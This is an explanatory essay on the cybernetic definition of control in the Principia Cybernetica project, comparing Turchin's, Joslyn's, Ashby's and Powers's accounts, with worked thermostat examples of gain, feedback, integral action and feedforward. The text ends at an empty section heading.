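# Control as a one-way relation through a representation: the cybernetic regulator scheme and the description of agents

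## The parts of the scheme and where it came from

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. In cybernetics, control is a relation between two systems in which a controller acts on a controlled system and takes in information about it. One version of this idea comes from the Principia Cybernetica project, which began in 1989 as an attempt to build a complete philosophy on cybernetic concepts and publish it as a web of short linked pages. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, did most of the thinking about control, together with Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Johan Bollen. In their version, the controller may change the controlled system in any way, but the controlled system can affect the controller only by changing a representation inside the controller.

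An electric room heater with a thermostat has all the parts of the scheme. The heater is the controller, its heat output is the action, and the room is the controlled system. The representation is a small sensor whose electrical resistance changes as the air around it warms or cools, and the perception is its resistance at a given moment. A circuit measures the resistance and sets the current through the heating coil. The circuit and coil together are the agent in Turchin's narrow sense, the part of the controller that chooses actions, which need not have a mind.

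### Three diagrams

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a jointly written page from 1996, builds up the scheme in three drawings. The first has only two boxes, a controller C and a controlled system S, with an arrow in each direction. The arrow from C to S can represent any change of state, "including the destruction of S", while the arrow from S to C represents only the formation of a perception. If a heater scorched the curtains or burned the house down, that would count as its action on the room, but the room's only effect on the heater is a temperature reading. At this stage the difference is stipulated, and the drawing doesn't explain why S should have so little influence on C.

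The explanation comes when the authors open up the controller. Inside it they draw a representation, which they treat as an object whose states are perceptions, and an agent, which is responsible for the actions. S changes the representation, information flows from the representation to the agent, and the agent acts on S. No arrow runs from S straight to the agent, so S can affect the agent only as far as the changing states of the representation allow. The authors compare the representation to a filter, and from the filter they conclude that C controls S and S does not control C. (Whether that follows is a separate matter. A cold night does, after all, switch the heater on.)

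The fullest drawing adds detail on both sides. Within S, it separates the variables that the controller affects directly from those that it observes. Suppose the coil warms the air beside it while the sensor hangs on the far wall. The physics of the room connects the two. Warm air rises, mixes and loses heat to the walls, so the reading on the far wall changes some minutes later and by less. The authors call this connection the intrinsic dynamics of the system. The drawing also includes disturbances that act on the observed variables, as when somebody opens a window.

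The new part on the controller's side is a goal. The agent compares the representation with the goal and takes actions that tend to reduce the difference. The authors call this purposeful behaviour. The goal need not be a separate component. On most heaters it is the setting of a dial, but an engineer could solder in a fixed resistor instead, and the heater would still hold the room near 20 degrees. The goal would then be what the authors call "dissolved" in the system, although they expect a typical control system to have a goal that an observer can point to.

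The path now forms a feedback loop, from action through the room to perception and on to the next action. On this account, the relation can still be unequal because the two halves of the loop carry different kinds of influence.

Seven letters name the quantities involved.

| Symbol | Quantity | In the heated room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | State of the controlled system | Temperatures of air, walls and furniture throughout the room |
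| y | Observed variable, one aspect of s | Air temperature at the sensor |
| p | Perception, the state of the representation | Resistance of the sensor, read as a temperature |
| a | Action | Power of the coil, in watts |
| g | Goal | Setting of the dial |
| d | Disturbance, an influence on y that the controller does not choose | Cold air from an open window |
| G | Gain, the action for each unit of difference between g and p | 400 watts per degree, say |

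A good sensor keeps y and p nearly equal, so they are easy to confuse. But if the sensor hangs in direct sunlight, it may read 24 degrees (p) while the air is at 16 (y). The heater then stays off in a cold room, because the agent responds to p and has no other access to y.

### From purpose to constraint

The goal is the oldest part of the scheme. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to classify the behaviour of all objects, living or not, and to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to work out from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The signal was what mattered in such a device. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early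 look back at this work, treats energy as unimportant and information as what travels round the circuit.

The 1943 essay defines both output and input broadly. Output is any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object "in any manner". The 1996 scheme keeps the broad definition of output but narrows that of input, which has to pass through a representation.

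The vocabulary of constraint and regulation came from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states of a thing. A constraint exists when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another. In his account of regulation, a regulator protects a set of "essential variables" by countering disturbances from the environment.

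Turchin began with messages rather than with purpose or variety. *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* (Turchin, 1991) divides messages into descriptions and imperatives and defines control by combining them: C controls S if C receives statements from S and sends commands to S. Turchin wrote that this holds in well-organised systems, but that in general a controller may also alter the controlled system directly. Whether it is sending commands or intervening directly depends on where one draws the boundaries. A driver who turns the car's wheels changes the state of the car, but if the steering wheel is treated as a channel, the driver is sending commands to the wheels. An operator who steers a missile by remote control sends it commands, but if the channel is counted as part of the missile, the operator is intervening directly.

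Turchin meant the concept of control to be broad, as his third example shows. Someone who uses a metalanguage, a language for talking about another language, receives descriptions of that other language, classifies its sentences and constructs new ones. Turchin counts this as control too, with the language being described as the controlled system.

The relation is already unequal in 1991, with reports going one way and orders the other, but there is no account of what a statement does when it arrives. A shout of "fire" describes a fact and also empties a building, so the grammatical form of a message does not determine how strongly it affects the receiver. The later scheme addresses this by specifying where the effect occurs. A message from S can change the representation, and whatever follows happens inside the controller. Heylighen and Joslyn (1996), in *Other Definitions of Control*, describe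 the rival definitions on the site as either equivalent to the new one or special cases of it. Turchin himself describes statements and commands as a special case.

A second definition, from 1992, quoted in Joslyn's *Semantic Control Systems* (1995), went to the opposite extreme. Under this definition, a controller C controls an object O if the actions of C "result in a constraint on the freedom of O". Freedom here means only that O has some variety, that it could be one way or another. The definition clearly draws on Ashby, but it has no return path, and so no perception or representation.

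Joslyn shows how broad the 1992 definition is with the example of a ball that rolls down a hillside, loses speed to friction and comes to rest at the bottom of the valley. The slope and the friction have reduced the places where the ball can end up to one, so by that definition they control the ball. Joslyn argues that if every stable equilibrium counted, control systems would be everywhere and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Control in the engineer's sense is active, as if the ball stayed at one spot on the valley wall while the valley changed shape underneath it. He therefore kept the 1992 wording for a general sense of control and added a stricter sense, in which the object stays steady although its surroundings vary in ways that would otherwise move it.

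Joslyn and Turchin use the letter C differently. Joslyn's C, in the stricter sense, is the environment that produces the disturbances (for a thermostat, the fluctuating temperature outside), while Turchin's C is the organism or device that copes with them.

### Why Turchin starts from action

Joslyn remarks that Turchin had by then moved beyond the 1992 definition. Turchin did so through metaphysics, in *The Cybernetic Ontology of Action* (1993), where he changed Schopenhauer's formula that the world is will and representation to action and representation, with action coming first.

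Turchin's motive is clearest in his dialogue *Epistemology*, which Joslyn cites as a text of 1995. His theory of evolution was built on what he called metasystem transitions, in which a number of similar systems come together under a new mechanism that controls them, as human beings do when they form a society. He needed a concept of control for this theory, but he found the one in the cybernetic literature too narrow because it often meant keeping some variable constant, which he preferred to call regulation. One of his standard examples of a metasystem transition was the invention of formal logic, which turned mathematical proofs into objects that mathematicians could study and manipulate but did not involve keeping a variable constant. Turchin wanted a notion of control general enough to count among the main features of being, and he concluded that he had to say what being is before he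 could define control.

Turchin uses the example of a teapot to argue against starting from objects. As someone walks round a table looking at the teapot, the image on her retina keeps changing, yet she goes on seeing the same teapot. Let r be her present representation and f_a(r) the representation she expects after an action a, such as a step to the left. If the representation r′ that she gets matches, so that f_a(r) = r′, her perception of the object is confirmed. Turchin identifies the object with the whole family of functions f_a, one for each action of looking, moving or touching. Castles on a desert horizon that vanish as the traveller approaches fail this test, and we call them a mirage. On this account, an object is a stability in what follows from actions, so it cannot be more basic than actions.

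Turchin treats states in the same way. A state of the world is the set of all actions that can take place in it, and two states with the same set are one state. He claims that actions cannot be reduced to states in turn, because one cannot build change out of static terms, and he appeals to Zeno's paradoxes. This argument is weaker than the one about the teapot. Mathematicians and control engineers routinely describe a change as a pair of states, before and after, or as a function from times to states. Turchin could reply that such a pair only records the change, but then the dispute would be about what is fundamental rather than what one can define. He also points out that Planck's constant is a quantum of the physical quantity called action. His partner in the dialogue objects that the shared word may be a coincidence, and Turchin grants that it may.

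*Action*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page that Turchin first wrote in 1991, gives a simpler reason. Different observers may represent the same action differently, but the action either took place or did not.

The dialogue defines control in this vocabulary. An agent is formally an organised set of actions, and causation occurs when one agent's action restricts the freedom of another. Each arrow in the drawing represents such a restriction. The agent A′ in the controlling system restricts agents in S, S restricts the representation R′, and R′ restricts A′. The constraint from the 1992 definition now applies along every link, including the return path, which that definition lacked. Turchin's most basic example is an organism in its environment, with action, sensation and decision as the three links. Another example is a computer, which can change its data freely, while the data influence the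 computer only through conditional instructions, such as a test of whether x is less than y. A further drawing adds a goal, G′.

The joint page, written a year later in 1996, describes the scheme in terms of subsystems and variables and keeps little of the metaphysics. In the dialogue, R′ is itself an agent whose actions S restricts, whereas on the joint page the representation is an object with states. This difference does not matter for the sensor in a heater, but "object" is a strained description of an animal's visual system, which does a good deal of processing on what reaches the eye. Still, the scheme does not seem to need the metaphysics. Someone who thinks the world consists of objects can draw the same boxes and arrows, and Turchin tells his partner in the dialogue that he is quite ready to speak that way.

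### The pages nobody wrote

Below the 1996 text, the project listed further pages on goal, regulation, conflict and communication. Each is labelled "[empty]", which on Principia Cybernetica Web means that the page has a menu of links but no text. The authors had added a goal to their fullest drawing but left the page that should have explained it without text. Eleven years later, all four pages still had the same label in the site's *Expandable Table of Contents*. The site's *Properties of a Control System* remained a list of headings, including the filtering of the controlled system and the amplification of the control signal.

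Some of what is missing appears in other texts. In the dialogue, Turchin gives a rule for goals. If a variable x is above its desired value x₀, the agent acts to lower it, and if x is below x₀, the agent acts to raise it. Turchin and Heylighen (1996), in *Special Cases of Control*, define conflict in one line as interaction between control systems with distinct goals. *Regulation*, a dictionary entry on the same site, Principia Cybernetica Web, requires only that a system "nearly compensate" for changes.

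Anything quantitative has to come from outside the project. William T. Powers, an American theorist who held that behaviour serves to control perception, had drawn a similar loop and written equations for it. Heylighen compares the two in *Powers' Definition of Control* on Principia Cybernetica Web, and calls Powers's version quantitative and the project's qualitative. Powers's reference signal r is the goal g, and the amplification factor K is the gain G. Ashby's theory of variety addresses how many different disturbances a regulator can cope with.

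The drawback of borrowing from these two is that both wrote mainly about regulation, the narrower idea that Turchin had wanted to move beyond. His colleagues Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) also moved back towards it, defining control in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* as the "maintenance of a goal by active compensation of perturbations". Turchin's logician, who turns proofs into objects of study, does not seem to meet this definition.

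## Why the influence is called one-way

The scheme lets the controller do anything to the controlled system, which can change only the representation in return. The authors left this claim in words and drawings on Principia Cybernetica Web, but it translates into three rules, in which a prime marks the next value of a quantity:

- s′ = F(s, a, d)
- p′ = M(p, s)
- a = U(p, g)

F stands for the physics of the room. The next state of the room depends on its present state, the heat coming in and disturbances such as an open window. M stands for the sensor. Its next reading depends on the state of the room and on its present reading, since a sensor takes a while to warm up. U is the agent's rule for choosing an action.

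The influence is called one-way because the action, a, enters the rule for the state of the room, s, without restriction, while s doesn't appear in the rule for a. The room can affect the action only by first changing p. No rule changes g, M or U, so nothing that happens in the room turns the dial, replaces the sensor or rewires the circuit. The action's effect on the room has no such limits, and F may put the room into a state from which it never recovers.

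### How much gets through the filter

If the representation is a filter, one can work out how much it lets through. Suppose the sensor is a simple contact that closes when the air is below 20 degrees and opens otherwise. With the dial fixed, U assigns one action to each reading, so the heater has at most two actions, and a room at 5 degrees gets the same heat as a room at 15. In the notation of information theory:

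I(s; a) ≤ I(s; p) ≤ log₂ N

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and N is the number of possible readings. The first step is the data-processing inequality. Nothing the agent does to a reading can add information about the room. With two readings the limit is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the contact is closed in only one reading out of ten, at most about 0.47 bits can get through. An agent that sometimes acts at random is subject to the same limit, because its random choices carry no information about the room.

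The same limit applies to Turchin's computer. The numbers x and y may take up 64 bits each, but testing whether x is less than y yields a single bit, which determines the branch the machine takes.

The limit holds for one step, and only if the agent has no memory apart from p. An agent that logged the last 20 readings could base its action on up to 20 bits. The goal g also has to be independent of the room. If someone turns up the dial because she is cold, the room also affects the heater through g, and we would have to count her as part of the controller, with her skin as another sensor.

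The limit applies to the number of different effects the room can have, not to their size or to how completely the room determines what the heater does. One bit is enough to switch on a 2,000-watt coil. If the dial is fixed and nothing in the heater is random, the room determines the reading and the reading determines what the heater does. In his dialogue for Principia Cybernetica, Turchin calls an agent with no freedom left a deterministic machine. The heater is such a machine, because the temperature at the sensor leaves it no freedom. So the authors' conclusion that S does not control C doesn't follow from the filter alone. For example, a person can turn the heater off through the representation by closing a warm hand around the sensor.

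A similar limit applies in the other direction. The perception and the goal affect the room only through a, so if the coil is either on or off, the room receives at most 1 bit per step from inside the heater. The two influences still differ in reach. The scheme lets heat alter any part of s, whereas temperature can alter only p, not g, M or U. Not every controller can alter every part of s, however. Turchin grants that control usually affects only some of the agents in S and mostly preserves its inner mechanics.

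### Non-symmetric, not asymmetric

The joint page on Principia Cybernetica Web calls control asymmetric, but its next paragraph allows two systems to be in mutual control. This is a contradiction if "asymmetric" has its strict logical sense, in which a relation never holds both ways between the same pair, as with "taller than". A relation is non-symmetric if it can hold one way without holding the other. Admiration is non-symmetric, since one person can admire another without being admired back, though two people may also admire each other.

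Turchin is more careful in the dialogue. When his partner asks whether control is antisymmetric, meaning that two different things cannot control each other, he replies, "No. Only that it is not symmetric." X may control Y while Y controls X, so the accurate word is "non-symmetric."

"Asymmetric" probably means instead that the two ends of a single control relation differ. A teacher and a pupil, for example, do different things, but two people can still teach each other, one teaching French and the other chess. The joint page describes mutual control as two such unequal relations combined. Turchin and Heylighen, however, list communication, conflict and cooperation as cases without this asymmetry, because the two systems' actions on each other are not fundamentally different. The project's own pages thus leave open whether two-way control is two unequal relations or one equal relation, and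 "non-symmetric" is compatible with both.

A stricter notion, power, really is one-way. Busseniers (2015), in *Is external control important for internal control?*, reports Stewart's definition of power as influencing something without being influenced in return. The examples are constraints, which may come from outside a process or be fixed features of the things taking part in it. A hillside has this power over a ball because it directs the ball without being changed by it. The heater doesn't have this power over the room, because the room influences it through its sensor, and the same is true of anything else with a working sensor.

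### The closed loop

The heater changes the room's temperature, which in turn changes what the heater does. Calling either the heater or the room the controller can therefore look like an arbitrary choice of starting point. The joint page describes the loop as closed and starts it with the controller's action, but only as seen from the controller, and one could just as well start with the room.

Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of his papers, answers this objection in a two-page essay called "The Asymmetry of Control" (1988). He draws two triangles, each of them an "agency" with one output. Each triangle receives the output of the other, plus a constant input from elsewhere. With g for the goal and G for the gain, his equations are:

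- a = G(g + p)
- p = E(a + d)

E is the environment's counterpart to the gain G, and it measures how much perception results from each unit of action and disturbance. Powers adds the inputs where most writers would subtract one from the other, so the loop can be stable only if G and E have opposite signs. So far the diagram looks the same upside down, because each triangle has one input from outside the loop, the goal for one and the disturbance for the other.

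Solving the two equations together gives:

- a = [GE / (1 − GE)] × (d + g/E)
- p = [GE / (1 − GE)] × (g + d/G)

If GE is a large negative number, the fraction in square brackets is close to −1. When G and E are both large, g/E and d/G are negligible, so a ≈ −d and p ≈ −g. Each triangle then makes the other's output match its own loose input, apart from the sign, and Powers concludes that each controls the other. When G is large and E is about 1, p is still close to −g, but a depends on g as much as on d. The table shows how much each output changes per unit of each input.

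| Effect of one unit | G = −100, E = 1 | G = −100, E = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal on perception | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Disturbance on perception | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Disturbance on action | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Goal on action | −0.99 | −0.01 |

In the first column, the controller sets the perception almost regardless of the disturbance. The environment can't set the action regardless of the goal, because a change of goal moves the action just as much as a disturbance does. In the second column, the environment can set the action almost regardless of the goal. Powers identifies the high-gain triangle with the organism and claims that environments normally lose some of the effect they pass on, so that E is below 1. On his account, control runs one way because of this difference between organisms and environments, not because of the shape of the loop.

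According to Heylighen's comparison on Principia Cybernetica Web, the project's scheme assumes the asymmetry, whereas Powers derives it from the relative size of two numbers, so for Powers control is a matter of degree. In the table, a unit of disturbance moves the perception by 0.01 in both columns, and a large E does harm only when G is small. This conflicts with Heylighen's further claim that a large E means poor control because it makes the perception very sensitive to disturbances.

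Comparing G with E is difficult, though, because they have different units. If a heater delivers 400 watts for each degree of error, in a room that warms by 0.01 degrees for each watt, G is far larger than E, ignoring signs. In kilowatts, G is 0.4 and E is 10, so E is larger. (The product is 4 in both cases.) Powers's argument needs a common scale for both halves of the loop, and physical power might work. The heater turns a signal of a few thousandths of a watt at the sensor into 2,000 watts at the coil, drawing the difference from the mains. The room has no power supply of its own, and only a little of the heat it receives reaches the sensor.

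In the dialogue for Principia Cybernetica, Turchin says that agents may be stronger or weaker depending on the energy they have available, but that we ignore this when we draw control schemes because it belongs to physics. Filtering and amplification have separate entries in the unfinished list of properties on Principia Cybernetica Web, and a system can filter without amplifying. For example, a 5-watt heater in a cathedral satisfies the filter condition perfectly, because the cathedral affects only the heater's temperature reading, but the heater is too weak to control the cathedral's temperature.

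### The weather and the heater

Joslyn has a different reason for calling the relation unequal. He writes that the regulator has to mirror what the environment does, "but not vice versa". The heater puts out more heat when the night turns colder, but turning the heater up by hand doesn't change the weather. One could test this by changing each in turn and watching the other.

Turchin stresses the controller's unrestricted effect on the controlled system, while Joslyn stresses a one-way constraint in the opposite direction, from the environment to the organism. The two accounts are compatible because Turchin compares the heater with the room and Joslyn compares it with the weather. The weather is d in the three rules. It appears on the right-hand side of the rule for s but has no rule of its own, so nothing in the loop can change it.

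How well the one-way description holds depends on the scale. An air conditioner that blows its waste heat into a small courtyard warms the outside air it is working against. One-way dependence on the weather is also common among things that control nothing. A puddle freezes on a cold night but has no noticeable effect on the weather. In Joslyn's account, the heater differs from the puddle because a regulator responds "appropriately", in a way that offsets the disturbance. This distinction rests mainly on what the response achieves rather than on which way the influence runs.

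### When the room breaks the heater

A fire will melt a thermostat, damp corrodes its contacts, and a falling shelf may smash it. None of these effects happens through a temperature reading, so the filter claim is false as a description of real heaters. It is even less accurate for organisms, because cold, hunger and predators often kill them.

In the dialogue, Turchin says that two men fighting affect each other through a second channel, blows, as well as through perception. He presents this as a destructive kind of mutual control, not as an exception to the filter. But physical damage alone isn't control, since a falling branch can do the same damage as a fist without controlling anybody.

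I think it is better to make the claim conditional on the controller being in working order than to treat it as an idealisation, like a frictionless slope in a physics problem. Let W be the set of room states in which the heater works, say air between −10 and 50 degrees with no fire and no flood. The rules for p and a hold only as long as s stays inside W. We can then say when to expect the claim to hold, and also explain what much of the hardware is for. The casing, fuse and insulation keep everything except the temperature from affecting the circuit, much as skin and skull protect an animal's brain.

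The filter is also connected to regulation. A heater that keeps the room near 20 degrees also keeps it inside W, which preserves the conditions the heater needs to work. If the heater sets the room on fire, it destroys itself too. Being allowed to destroy S is therefore of little use to a controller that is inside S, as organisms are.

Requiring C to be in working order makes the claim partly true by definition, because whenever S affects C by some other route, one can say that C was out of order. Turchin's computer shows how broadly one may have to define "working order". In a badly written program, an input that is too long for its place in memory can overwrite the address of the next instruction, and from then on the data determine what the machine does. No hardware has failed, so "working order" would have to include having no such mistakes in the program.

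Learning is hard to reconcile with the claim even when nothing goes wrong. A dog that has burned its nose on a stove behaves differently around stoves afterwards, so the environment seems to have changed U. One can keep the three rules by counting everything the dog remembers as part of p. But N is then the number of states its whole memory can be in, and the limit on what gets through the filter becomes very high.

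### Where the line runs

Turchin used the driver and the remotely guided missile to show that it matters where one draws the line across the outgoing path. The same is true of the return path. If the operator counts the missile's camera as part of the controlled system, the picture on her screen can serve as the representation. If she also counts the screen, the representation is the image on her retina. Each time the line moves toward the agent, the filter moves with it, until only the agent is left on her side and S acts on the agent directly.

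Joslyn draws the boundary of the control system further out. He accepts that the temperature of a room is physically "in the world", but places it logically inside the system, because the environment is by definition the source of variation, and a variable that the system holds steady can't be contributing to that variation. The room's temperature, as the thermometer shows it, is therefore inside with the heater, and only the weather is outside. This is why he and Turchin draw their arrows in opposite directions.

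This freedom threatens to make the filter claim empty. Wherever one draws a line around a system, something just inside it will change first, and one can always call that thing a representation. One can even swap the labels, treating the room as the controller and the heater as the controlled system. The heater's warmth changes the air temperature but not the colour of the walls or the position of the furniture, so the air temperature might count as the room's representation of the heater, and the warming of the sensor as the room's action. The filter condition does not rule this out.

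The room cannot be the controller for other reasons: it has no power supply to amplify a small change in the air into a large effect on the heater, and no goal to compare the temperature with. The filter claim regains some content if we fix the boundary before examining what crosses it. An engineer who has decided that the heater ends at its casing can vary the room's temperature, light and humidity and check whether anything inside the casing changes besides the reading. Joslyn attributes a similar position to Ashby, who held that a system's boundaries are arbitrary and depend on the observer, while the attributes of what lies inside them are physically real.

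## How comparison with a goal produces regulation

The agent's rule, a = U(p, g), leaves open how the action depends on the perception and the goal. In the simplest case, the agent subtracts one from the other and acts in proportion to the difference. This is enough to produce regulation, and we can calculate how good that regulation is.

Suppose that on a winter night the room would settle at −10 degrees with the heater off. This is the disturbance, d. If we measure the action in degrees of warming instead of watts, the gain G is a plain number. With an accurate sensor, the loop is:

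- y = a + d
- p = y
- a = G(g − p)

Substituting gives y = G(g − y) + d, and collecting the terms in y gives:

y = (Gg + d) / (1 + G)

The room's temperature is a weighted average of the goal and the disturbance, where the goal's weight is the gain, G, and the disturbance's weight is 1. With the dial at 20, a disturbance of −10 and a gain of 9, the room settles at (180 − 10)/10, or 17 degrees. With a gain of 99, it settles at 19.7 degrees. A heater that delivers 400 watts per degree, in a room that warms by 0.01 degrees per watt, has a gain of 4, so the room settles at 14 degrees.

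The room never reaches 20 degrees because the heat depends on the shortfall. At 17 degrees the difference is 3, and 9 × 3 = 27 degrees of warming is exactly enough to lift the room from −10 to 17. At 20 degrees the heat would stop and the room would cool again. In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) explain in general terms that, under a disturbance, the remaining error is just large enough to keep the output going.

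The formula holds only if the coil can deliver the power that the agent's rule sets. A 2,000-watt coil can warm this room by only 20 degrees, so the room would stay at 10, and increasing the gain would not warm it further.

### A sensor that reads too high

If the sensor hangs above a warm pipe and reads 2 degrees too high, then p = y + 2, and the room settles at y = (G(g − 2) + d)/(1 + G).

| Gain | Room, accurate sensor | Perception, faulty sensor | Room, faulty sensor |
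| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| 99 | 19.70 | 19.72 | 17.72 |
| 999 | 19.97 | 19.97 | 17.97 |

As the gain rises, the perception approaches 20 and the room approaches 18. The heater therefore controls its representation, and it controls the room only as far as the representation follows the room. A high gain reduces the effect of the weather on the room, but it does not correct the sensor's error. The false reading lowers the room temperature by 1.6 degrees at a gain of 4 and by almost exactly 2 degrees at a gain of 999.

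### Going round the loop in time

The algebra treats everything in the loop as simultaneous. If we instead calculate one step at a time, the corrections grow. The room starts at −10 degrees, 30 below the goal, so a gain of 9 calls for 270 degrees of warming. That puts the room at 260, and the difference is now −240. The heater would then have to cool the room by 2,160 degrees.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, shows that a calculation of this kind settles only if the gain is below 1, because it lets the output jump to its computed value at each step. A real coil takes time to warm up, so Powers moves the output only a fraction K of the way toward that value at each step. The best K is 1/(1 + G), where G is the gain, and at twice that value the loop oscillates forever. For a gain of 9, the best K is 0.1.

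| K | Room temperature at successive steps, starting from −10 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.5, 10.3, 13.6, and so on up to 17 |
| 0.10 | 17 at once, and then no change |
| 0.15 | 30.5, 10.3, 20.4, settling at 17 |
| 0.20 | 44, −10, 44, −10, without end |

At a gain of 99, the best K is only 0.01. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken gives the general rule that a system with a higher gain has to respond more slowly.

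The remaining error disappears if the heater instead adjusts its heat at each step in proportion to the difference, so that the new a is the old a plus k(g − p). Engineers call this integral action. The heat stops changing only when p equals g, and by then the adjustments have added up to the 30 degrees of warming that the room needs. With k at 0.5, the room goes from −10 to 5, 12.5, 16.25 and on to 20. A sensor that reads 2 degrees high still leaves the room at 18, because the perception settles at 20. Some error also remains while the disturbance is changing. If the night gets colder by 1 degree at every step, the room stays 2 degrees below the goal.

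Delay can keep integral action from settling. With k at 1 and a fresh reading at every step, the room would reach 20 in a single step. If each reading is one step old, the temperature goes −10, 20, 50, 50, 20, −10, −10, 20 and never settles, because when the room first reaches 20, the agent is still acting on the reading of −10 and adds another 30 degrees. Without the delay, the temperature would eventually settle for any k below 2. With a delay of one step, k has to stay below 1, and with two steps, below about 0.62.

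The formula does not show whether a balance point is stable. If somebody wires the heater backwards, so that G is −9, it still gives a plausible 23.75 degrees. This is a real balance point, but an unstable one, like a pencil balanced on its tip. A slightly cooler room gets less heat and cools further, while a slightly warmer one gets more heat until the coil reaches its limit. This is positive feedback, and Powers warns that the algebra gives spurious answers at such gains.

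### Three rules out of 27

The backwards heater has a sensor, a goal and a closed loop, but it doesn't regulate, because the agent's rule doesn't suit the room. To work out how rare suitable rules are, Joslyn imagines a simple organism at a thermocline, the boundary in the sea between warm water above and cold water below. The organism has three perceptions (too hot, too cold, just right) and three actions (go up, go down, do nothing). A rule assigns one action to each perception, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules.

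Only 3 of the 27 rules regulate. All three send the organism down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, but they differ in what it does when the temperature is right. The best of the three has it do nothing then, because that saves effort. Narrowing 27 rules to 3 takes log₂(27/3), or 3.17, bits of selection. Half of these bits specify the response to heat and half the response to cold, since each response is one action out of three.

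These bits measure the choice of U itself, not the information that passes through a sensor at every step. Natural selection makes this choice for the organism, and an engineer makes it for the heater. Joslyn stresses that no law of nature fixes the choice. Physics determines what happens when the organism swims down, but it doesn't require the organism to swim down when it is too hot.

Joslyn's further claim that the other 24 rules produce positive feedback and runaway behaviour is too strong. With 15 of them, the organism swims the wrong way when the water is too hot, when it is too cold, or in both cases. With the other 9, it fails to respond to at least one of these conditions and stays in uncomfortable water. Which rules regulate also depends on how the water's temperature changes with depth. In an ice-covered lake, the colder water lies on top, so Joslyn's three rules would drive the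 organism away from the temperature it needs.

### The dial and the soldered resistor

A heater with its goal built in might follow the rule a = 180 − 9p. This equals 9(20 − p), so the heater always behaves like one with its dial set to 20, although it has no part that stands for 20. Its goal is the ratio of 180 to 9, the reading at which the heat stops. Powers and colleagues note that some devices likewise have no separate comparator (the part that subtracts the perception from the goal), because the output part responds directly to the difference between two signals.

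The difference matters when somebody wants a warmer room. She can turn the dial to 22 if the heater has one, but otherwise an engineer has to change the constant from 180 to 198. If he raises the gain from 9 to 10 and leaves the constant at 180, he unintentionally lowers the goal to 18.

When the goal is separate, another controller can also adjust it. Powers and colleagues base their theory of behaviour on this. In their model, the output of a higher control system is a goal for lower systems, which adjust the muscles until the sensation of effort or position matches it. The higher system doesn't drive the muscles itself, because two systems driving the same muscle would work against each other.

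An observer can estimate a goal from outside, even when it is built in. Powers does this by taking the value that the input has when no disturbance acts on it. The estimate is close to the goal only at high gain. With a goal of 20 degrees and d at zero, the formula gives 18 degrees for a gain of 9 and 19.8 for a gain of 99.

### Walls and weather forecasts

*Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001), a page on Principia Cybernetica Web, compares feedback with two other ways to keep a room warm. One is buffering, which is passive damping. A thick wall reduces the effect of outdoor temperature swings, but without a heater it can't keep the room warmer than the average outdoor temperature.

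Feedforward acts on a disturbance before it has affected the room. If an outdoor sensor reads −10, the circuit can supply 30 degrees of warming straight away, and the room stays at exactly 20. The sensor's reading is also a representation, but of the disturbance d instead of the room temperature y. The heater doesn't affect this reading, so there is no feedback loop.

Feedforward fails when something happens that its sensor doesn't register. In Heylighen and Joslyn's example, somebody in the room turns on the oven. If the oven adds 5 degrees, the feedforward heater doesn't adjust and the room goes to 25, while a feedback heater with a gain of 99 holds it at 19.75. Feedforward also depends on an accurate estimate of how much heat the coil delivers. If an ageing coil delivers a tenth less than the circuit assumes, the room drops to 17 degrees with feedforward but cools by only about 0.03 degrees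 with feedback.

Heylighen and Joslyn's claim that the errors of feedforward accumulate and eventually destroy the system is true of some systems but not all. It holds for a ship whose navigator estimates its position from speed and heading alone, because nothing corrects earlier errors. The heated room loses heat faster as it warms, so it stays 5 degrees too warm instead of continuing to heat up.

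Feedback's weakness, by contrast, is that it can respond to an error only after the error appears. This delay usually does little harm. A room cools slowly, for example, so a sensitive thermostat can act when the temperature has dropped by only a tenth of a degree. But feedback is too slow when the first error could be fatal. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that someone who sees a gun aimed at her should move before she feels the bullet. Feedforward and feedback work well together. If feedforward supplies the heat that the forecast predicts will be needed and feedback with a gain of 9 corrects the remaining error, the oven's 5-degree error shrinks to half a degree.

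### Ashby's regulator and Powers's organism

Joslyn maps the parts of the loop onto older schemes, including those of Ashby and Powers. Powers's view of behaviour as the control of perception, now called perceptual control theory, places the goals inside the organism.

| Part of the loop | Ashby's regulator | Perceptual control theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed variable, y | Essential variables | Controlled variable |
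| Perception, p | No separate part | Perceptual signal |
| Goal, g | Set of acceptable values | Reference signal |
| Agent | Regulator | Comparator and output function |
| Disturbance, d | Disturbances from the environment | Disturbance |

Ashby's goal is a range of values, all equally good. For Powers it is a single value at any moment, and the response grows with the distance from it. They also differ about where the regulator gets its information. Joslyn discusses a 1970 paper in which Ashby and Roger Conant distinguish "cause control" (feedforward), where the regulator gets its information from the disturbance, from "error control" (feedback), where it gets it from the result. Conant and Ashby preferred cause control because it can in principle be perfect, whereas error control has to leave some variation. Joslyn replies that a regulator using cause control would have to compensate exactly,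 and in time, for every possible disturbance, which real organisms can't do.

Marken sums up perceptual control theory in two high-gain approximations, which in the notation used here are p ≈ g and a ≈ g − d.

### Holding a cursor still

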